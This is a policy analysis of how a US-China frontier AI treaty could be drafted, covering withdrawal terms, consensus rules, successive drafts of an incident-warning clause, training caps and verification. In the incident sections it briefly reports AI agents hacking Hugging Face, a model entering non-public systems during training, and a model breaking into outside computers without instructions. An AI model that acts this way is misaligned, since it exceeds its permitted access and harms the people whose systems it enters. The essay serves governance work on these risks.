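Leaving out a withdrawal clause wouldn't necessarily keep states in a treaty. International law usually forbids states from leaving a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal, but there are exceptions, and a government can stop complying. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023 without withdrawing.

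Finke also found that none of the treaties surveyed lists conditions for ending it once it has succeeded. That would be a serious gap in an AI agreement, since most supporters of limits want to lift them once development is safe. A fixed end date is easy to check but unrelated to the danger, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. Conditions based on progress in safety research would track the danger better, but nobody knows how to write them yet.

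Finke proposes an initial five-year limit and a new organisation that would spend those years writing the conditions. If the parties can't agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

The four months come from an estimate of how quickly an outsider could catch up. Developers have built a data centre of the size used for frontier training in as little as about four months. If a country outside the agreement got enough chips and started building, a member that gave notice at once would be free to respond by the time the outsider finished. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI.

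This calculation gives more protection to a country that leaves than to those that stay. A member with large data centres that already run permitted models wouldn't need to build anything. It could give notice, prepare a training run and start it the day after its duties ended. The others would get four months' warning, which might not be enough if the departing country's new model gave it a lasting lead. A longer notice period would protect both sides better, with a shorter one only when inspectors confirm that an outsider is building.

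Consensus also gives the advantage to whoever prefers the default, which is what happens if the parties can't agree after five years. If the limits then lapse, a government that wants to race only has to refuse every proposed condition. If the limits continue until everyone agrees to lift them, the most cautious government can keep them forever. Finke mentions letting a chosen group of parties decide instead, and the mixed voting rule above would be one way to do it. An automatic two-year extension would be a reasonable default because it would prevent a sudden race without making the limits permanent.

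A state that leaves should lose everything it got from the package. This is easy to arrange for rented computing power and incident warnings, but impossible for chips or model weights it already has. The drafter should therefore spread benefits that nobody can take back over time, so that a state always has something to lose by leaving.

### Which features would carry over?

The verdicts in this table are inferences from the negotiations in the last column.

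| Feature | Verdict | Reason | Case behind the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A draft that commits nobody until the end | Transfers well | Rivals can explore trades without conceding | Law of the Sea, 1975 |
| Asking for criticism instead of rival drafts | Transfers well | It reveals interests and keeps one person responsible for the wording | EU Code of Practice |
| Shared technical models and definitions | Transfers well | Rivals can accept an analysis without giving in to each other | The seabed mining model |
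| A single drafter | Transfers with changes | Both powers must choose the drafter, who should consult them before changing a compromise | Engo's mining articles, 1977 |
| Package deals | Transfers with changes | Urgent measures should stand alone, and benefits should arrive in stages | Law of the Sea, 1982 and 1994; H200 sales |
| Consensus | Transfers with changes | Only states whose participation is essential should have a veto | Autonomous weapons talks |
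| Required ratifications | Transfers with changes | The list should be very short | Test-ban treaty |
| Ban on reservations | Transfers with changes | It works only if outsiders can't get the benefits free | Law of the Sea navigation rules |
| A vote to overcome holdouts | Does not transfer against the United States or China | Neither can be bound without its agreement | Law of the Sea, 1982 |
| A mediator who can offer aid and make threats | Does not transfer | No outsider has that much influence over both powers | Camp David |
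| Vague wording on duties that need quick action | Does not transfer | Each side would act on its own reading in an emergency | The settlement freeze |
| Fixed rules meant to last for decades | Does not transfer | Models, chips and the balance of power change too quickly | H200 sales; proposed computing thresholds |

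## How would one frontier AI clause be drafted, and where would drafting stop helping?

Redrafting could probably turn a vague duty to warn about AI incidents into a clause that both the United States and China could use. It would help much less with a cap on training, because no wording will satisfy a government that doesn't want a cap. Even a clause that both governments accept may go out of date, require checks that expose secrets, or depend on companies that had no part in the talks.

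### A duty to warn about incidents

By mid-November 2026, the United States and China had not said publicly what their planned channel for AI incidents would cover, who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

In this invented example, a drafter tries to write the missing clause. The objections are guesses based on existing laws and on what officials and experts have said. The drafter starts with one line:

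> **Draft 1.** Parties shall promptly report serious incidents.

Both governments would ask what "serious" means. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. One government might call the hack an ordinary computer crime, while the other might call it a loss of control over AI.

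They would also worry about what a warning would reveal. If Washington reports that a model has broken into a power station's software, Beijing learns what American models can do and perhaps which power stations are vulnerable. Beijing might fear that other countries would treat its warnings as admissions of fault and demand compensation.

Draft 1 also doesn't specify who sends the warning. Lim and Kok note that in 1999 American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Finally, the draft binds only governments, although companies develop and run most of the models.

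The drafter's second version deals with the first two objections:

> **Draft 2.**
>
> 1. Each Party shall warn the others within 24 hours after any of its authorities learns that one of these events has happened or is likely to happen:
>
> (a) a frontier model has given someone substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
>
> (b) someone has stolen the weights of a frontier model;
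>
> (c) a frontier model has broken into outside computers without instructions to do so, or its developer cannot stop it;
>
> (d) an AI system has caused deaths or serious damage in another country.
>
> 2. The warning shall state what kind of event it is, when it began, whether it is continuing, which countries it may affect and whom to contact. It may leave out technical details.
>
> 3. A warning is not an admission of fault.

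The list of triggers replaces the word "serious". In the list, "weights" means the numbers that make up a trained model. The first three triggers don't require anyone to have been hurt, and they are close to a list in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). That paper argues for warnings before harm occurs when there is little time to act, when severe and irreversible harm is likely, and when nobody can see both the cause and the result. For example, a developer may notice that a model has explained how to make a pathogen but can't see whether the user goes on to make one.

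Current laws mostly cover incidents that have already caused harm. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), California's AI safety law counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury, and New York has adopted the same definition. The two imaginary governments that earlier settled on "death or serious damage" would likewise not hear about stolen weights until somebody used them to do harm.

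The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) does better than this. It covers an accident from which a release of radioactive material "occurs or is likely to occur", if the release may cross a border and affect another state's safety.

The 24-hour deadline replaces "promptly", but when the 24 hours start matters just as much. An example comes from the International Health Regulations, which require governments to report dangerous outbreaks. WHO's (2023) compilation of proposed amendments contains two rival wordings of a time limit for assessing an outbreak, one from Russia and Malaysia and one from India, the United States and New Zealand. Both allowed 48 hours from when the national contact office received the information. The five governments practically agreed, but the compilation made them appear to disagree. A drafter working on a single text would have quickly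 merged the two wordings.

The article that governments adopted in 2024, reproduced by the Council of the EU, contains neither wording. It gives a country 24 hours to issue a warning after assessing an outbreak, so a slow assessment delays the warning. Draft 2 avoids this by counting the time limit from when any authority learns of the event.

Paragraphs 2 and 3 address the fear of disclosing too much. They let a government report that a theft is under way without explaining how the thief got in, and they prevent anyone from citing the warning as an admission of fault.

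### What would the parties still dislike?

A government can't pass on information its companies haven't given it, and under Draft 2 the deadline for passing it on doesn't start if the developer stays silent. The list of triggers will also go out of date, and nobody has yet agreed to receive the notifications.

A more awkward problem is that the United States would hardly agree to warn China about an operation it believed China was running. In one of the ten cases that Gomez and colleagues studied, a group linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries.

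The third draft tries to deal with all of this:

> **Draft 3.**
>
> 1. Each Party shall warn the others within 24 hours after any of its authorities learns that an event listed in the Annex has happened or is likely to happen. It need not warn a Party if it has good reason to believe that Party caused the event deliberately.
>
> 2–3. *(As in Draft 2.)*
>
> 4. Each Party shall require developers of frontier models under its jurisdiction to report such events to its authorities within 12 hours. It shall not use a prompt report as evidence against the developer that made it.
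>
> 5. Each Party shall name an office that can send and receive warnings at any hour. The Parties shall test the channel every month and hold a joint exercise twice a year.
>
> 6. Experts chosen by the Parties shall review the Annex every six months. A change binds each Party that does not reject it within 60 days. A Party that rejects a change has no right to warnings under it.

The triggers move to the annex, where experts can change them without reopening the treaty. Paragraph 4 applies to companies. Its deadline is much shorter than the two to 15 days the EU's AI Act gives companies to report serious incidents, so developers would probably complain. The drafter could answer that a first report needs only a few lines.

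The promise not to use promptly filed reports as evidence is modeled on aviation, where investigators look into near misses without assigning blame. A careless company could report early to protect itself, but regulators could still punish it using other evidence.

Paragraph 5 settles who sends and receives warnings. It also gives officials practice. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the question is whether the two countries would use such a mechanism effectively. A clause can require a monthly test, but it can't make officials answer a call during a crisis.

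The table applies Draft 3, with Draft 2's triggers in its annex, to four real cases. The answers are judgements because the public facts are incomplete.

| Case | Would Draft 3 require a warning? |
|---|---|
| About 700 OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face | Yes, if nobody had told them to |
| During training, an OpenAI model enters non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service | Probably, although OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual records |
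| A group linked to the Chinese state uses Claude Code for espionage | To other countries, if it was likely to cause serious damage; not to China |
| Users of the chatbot Grok make sexualised images of people without their consent, at up to 6,700 an hour | Probably not, because the triggers describe single events |

The Australian case suggests that the third trigger may be too broad. Gomez and colleagues would give near misses a lower level of alert, and a drafter could allow a week for these. They also point out that the harm from the Grok images built up over time, so a rule applied to each image separately would miss it. They suggest that regulators watch for abnormal increases in such harms. This monitoring probably belongs in a different clause, because governments don't need an emergency channel for harm that continues for months.

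Real negotiators would be less cooperative than these imaginary ones, whose objections can all be answered. Still, the objections are about how to give a warning, and either side could raise them without wanting fewer warnings. A single text should help most with disagreements of this kind.

### Why would a training cap stall?

Suppose that the drafter now tries a cap on training:

> No Party shall allow a training run that uses more than 10^25 computing operations.

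The drafter asks what is wrong with the draft. Washington answers that China would catch up, a reason President Trump has given for resisting calls to slow AI development (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The drafter therefore freezes each country at its present level. Beijing now objects. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) is probably right that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

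The drafter can keep trying:

| Revision | Likely American response | Likely Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| The same cap for both | China catches up | Acceptable, if the checks are |
| A lower cap for China | Acceptable, if the checks are | China stays second |
| A cap far above any planned training run | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Parties "should consider" a cap | Acceptable | Acceptable |

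The first two revisions move the loss from one country to the other. The last two are acceptable because they don't limit anything. Negotiators on autonomous weapons also moved toward weaker wording in November, when they replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the reference to prohibitions.

Bargaining over the number wouldn't help either. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found that proposed bans start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold range. Two governments that both want a cap could agree on a number in between. But a government that prefers no cap will always ask for a higher number, and the drafter will learn from its criticism only that it wants to keep training.

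A conditional cap looks more promising:

> If testers from both Parties find that a model can do most of the work of developing its successor without human help, neither Party shall allow a training run larger than that model's until both agree that it is safe.

A government that thinks such models are far off would expect to give up little by accepting the clause, while one that thinks they are close would value it highly. Koh's profit-sharing option for seabed mining similarly appealed to both sides because they expected different profits. However, a government that wanted to keep racing could tell its testers to find nothing or train its models in secret, so the clause would work only with good verification.

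Otherwise, the pressure to agree has to come from outside the text. Salib argues that the United States must be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. That threat might persuade Beijing to accept a cap, but it wouldn't persuade an American president who opposes one. A package deal could also offer chips or trade to the side that loses from the cap, but that side would then be agreeing because of the compensation rather than the cap's wording.

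### Thresholds go out of date

A fixed cap gets weaker as algorithms improve, and Scher and colleagues expect this to happen quickly. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a limit of 10^25 operations would allow a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^25 operations to train today.

Lists of dangerous events also go out of date, though usually more slowly. According to PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), the health regulations covered six diseases in 1969 and only three after 1981 (cholera, yellow fever and plague). SARS, which spread around the world in 2003, was not one of them. The 2005 revision covers any event that may become an international health emergency.

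An amendable annex is the best remedy for both problems, and for computing thresholds the drafter could add an automatic reduction. At the rate of improvement assumed above, the threshold would fall by two-thirds every year unless the experts chose another figure, so a deadlock among them would no longer weaken it. The experts could base their figures on a shared technical model, as Koh's group did for mining. But a lower threshold is harder to enforce, because smaller data centres can break the rule.

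### Checks can expose secrets

Governments will not limit their own training without evidence that their rivals are doing the same. An inspector who can see enough to provide that evidence may also see how a company trains its models, or what a military uses them for. *Treaty-Following AI* calls this a trade-off between security and transparency, and proposes addressing it with AI agents that refuse to break a designated treaty. Each government would still have to check that its rivals were using such agents.

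Researchers have made progress on checks that reveal less private information. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes methods that let one side run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result without revealing the data. OpenMined, a nonprofit, demonstrated this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. Harack thinks current versions could protect commercial models but would be foolish to rely on against a determined attempt by the United States or China to break them. He suggests a highly secure data centre that both sides oversee. A fuller system would need a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

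Other work from 2025 and 2026 gives a similar picture:

- *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report that Harack co-wrote, found that verifying rules for AI in data centres looked possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort.
- *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms. Those that treaties need most, such as chips that count their own operations and proofs of how a developer trained a model, were still in research and development.
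- At the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers compared methods. Proving which model is running looked feasible with current methods. Proving how much computing a training run used, which a cap would require, was one of the directions for future research.
- Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, concluded that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

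Hidden data centres are a separate problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data going in and out of a declared cluster, even if the two sides have no chips that both trust. It doesn't cover how to find undeclared clusters. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verification between rival states, also leaves out undeclared clusters and treats them as more of a political problem than a technical one.

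Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such sites need cooling plants that look unusually large for the size of the building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. A government deliberately hiding a site might be able to conceal 10,000 chips or more. Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million of the world's 20 million or so advanced AI chips may have no traceable owner.

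A strict cap on training compute is much easier to break in secret than a loose one. Running at full rated speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in a little over a day but would need about three years to reach 10^27. Actual training is slower, but the larger run would still take a thousand times as long. A drafter who lowers the cap to reassure people worried about superintelligence may therefore make the agreement less credible.

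The best remedy for now is to include only promises that existing methods can check, and to add stricter ones as the methods improve. The incident clause needs less checking because hiding an incident, though harmful, doesn't give a government a lasting lead, and other countries may find out anyway.

### Companies are outside the room

Gomez and colleagues found that developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger before it causes harm, but have the least reason to report it. Lim and Kok list the lack of private-sector involvement among the weaknesses of the planned US-China alert system.

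National laws don't yet fill the gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that rules on reporting serious incidents were missing more often than rules in the other three areas it studied. Of 105 entries on incident reporting, 78 recorded no rule. Even the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models only to report "without undue delay", so the voluntary code's deadlines are useful.

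Governments can bind companies through a treaty by promising to regulate them at home. The nuclear accident convention makes states responsible for private operators by covering facilities of "persons or legal entities" under a state's jurisdiction or control. Draft 3 goes further by specifying what governments must require of developers. The duty should come with penalties for failing to report and protection for employees who report. The drafter should show the clause to companies from both countries before it is final, since they know whether they could detect each trigger in time.

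### Talks are slower than the technology

Leicht and Singer (2026) observe in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, it would fall almost 20,000-fold during talks as long as the nine-year Law of the Sea conference, and any computing threshold agreed in the first session would be useless by the last.

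Some talks are much faster. States adopted the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents exactly five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and it entered into force on 27 October, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. It now has 136 parties. The health regulations took far longer. PAHO dates the call for a revision to 1995, and governments adopted the new version ten years later, after SARS.

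The nuclear talks followed a recent disaster, covered a narrow subject and placed little burden on governments. An incident clause for AI already has the narrow subject and the light burden. Drafters can't control when a disaster happens, but a complete draft would let governments act quickly if one did. Scher and colleagues make the same argument for preparing their much stricter agreement in advance. Until then, the best approach is to start with the narrow clauses and not delay them for the difficult ones.

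### Which kind of flexible treaty?

Drafters have three main ways to keep a treaty up to date:

| Remedy | How it works | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendable annex | A change to a list or number binds every party that doesn't reject it | The health regulations | Suits details, but not new duties |
| Framework treaty with protocols | Governments agree on general aims first and negotiate detailed duties later | The 1985 ozone convention, followed by the Montreal Protocol in 1987 | Each protocol needs a new deal and new ratifications |
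| Scheduled review | The parties must meet at fixed times to reconsider the treaty | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, every five years | The meeting may agree on nothing, as in 2015 and 2022 |

An annex is the fastest of these, but only if the treaty sets short deadlines. According to a Government of Canada notice, countries had 18 months to reject one set of changes to the health regulations, which took effect after 24 months. That is too slow for AI, so Draft 3 allows only 60 days. Some governments, and probably the US Senate, would find 60 days too short for anything that imposed a large cost, but they might accept it for a list of events to report.

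A framework treaty would be easier to sign, because governments could put off the difficult parts. The ozone convention led to firm limits in about two and a half years, but the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons haven't adopted a new protocol since 2003. A framework would suit training limits, which governments aren't ready to accept, but it would be a poor reason to delay a duty to warn, which they could agree on now.

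Scheduled reviews work best with a default that applies if the review meeting fails. For incident warnings, the existing list should stay in force. For a training cap, the threshold should keep falling on its automatic schedule, so that a government wanting a weaker limit has to persuade the others.
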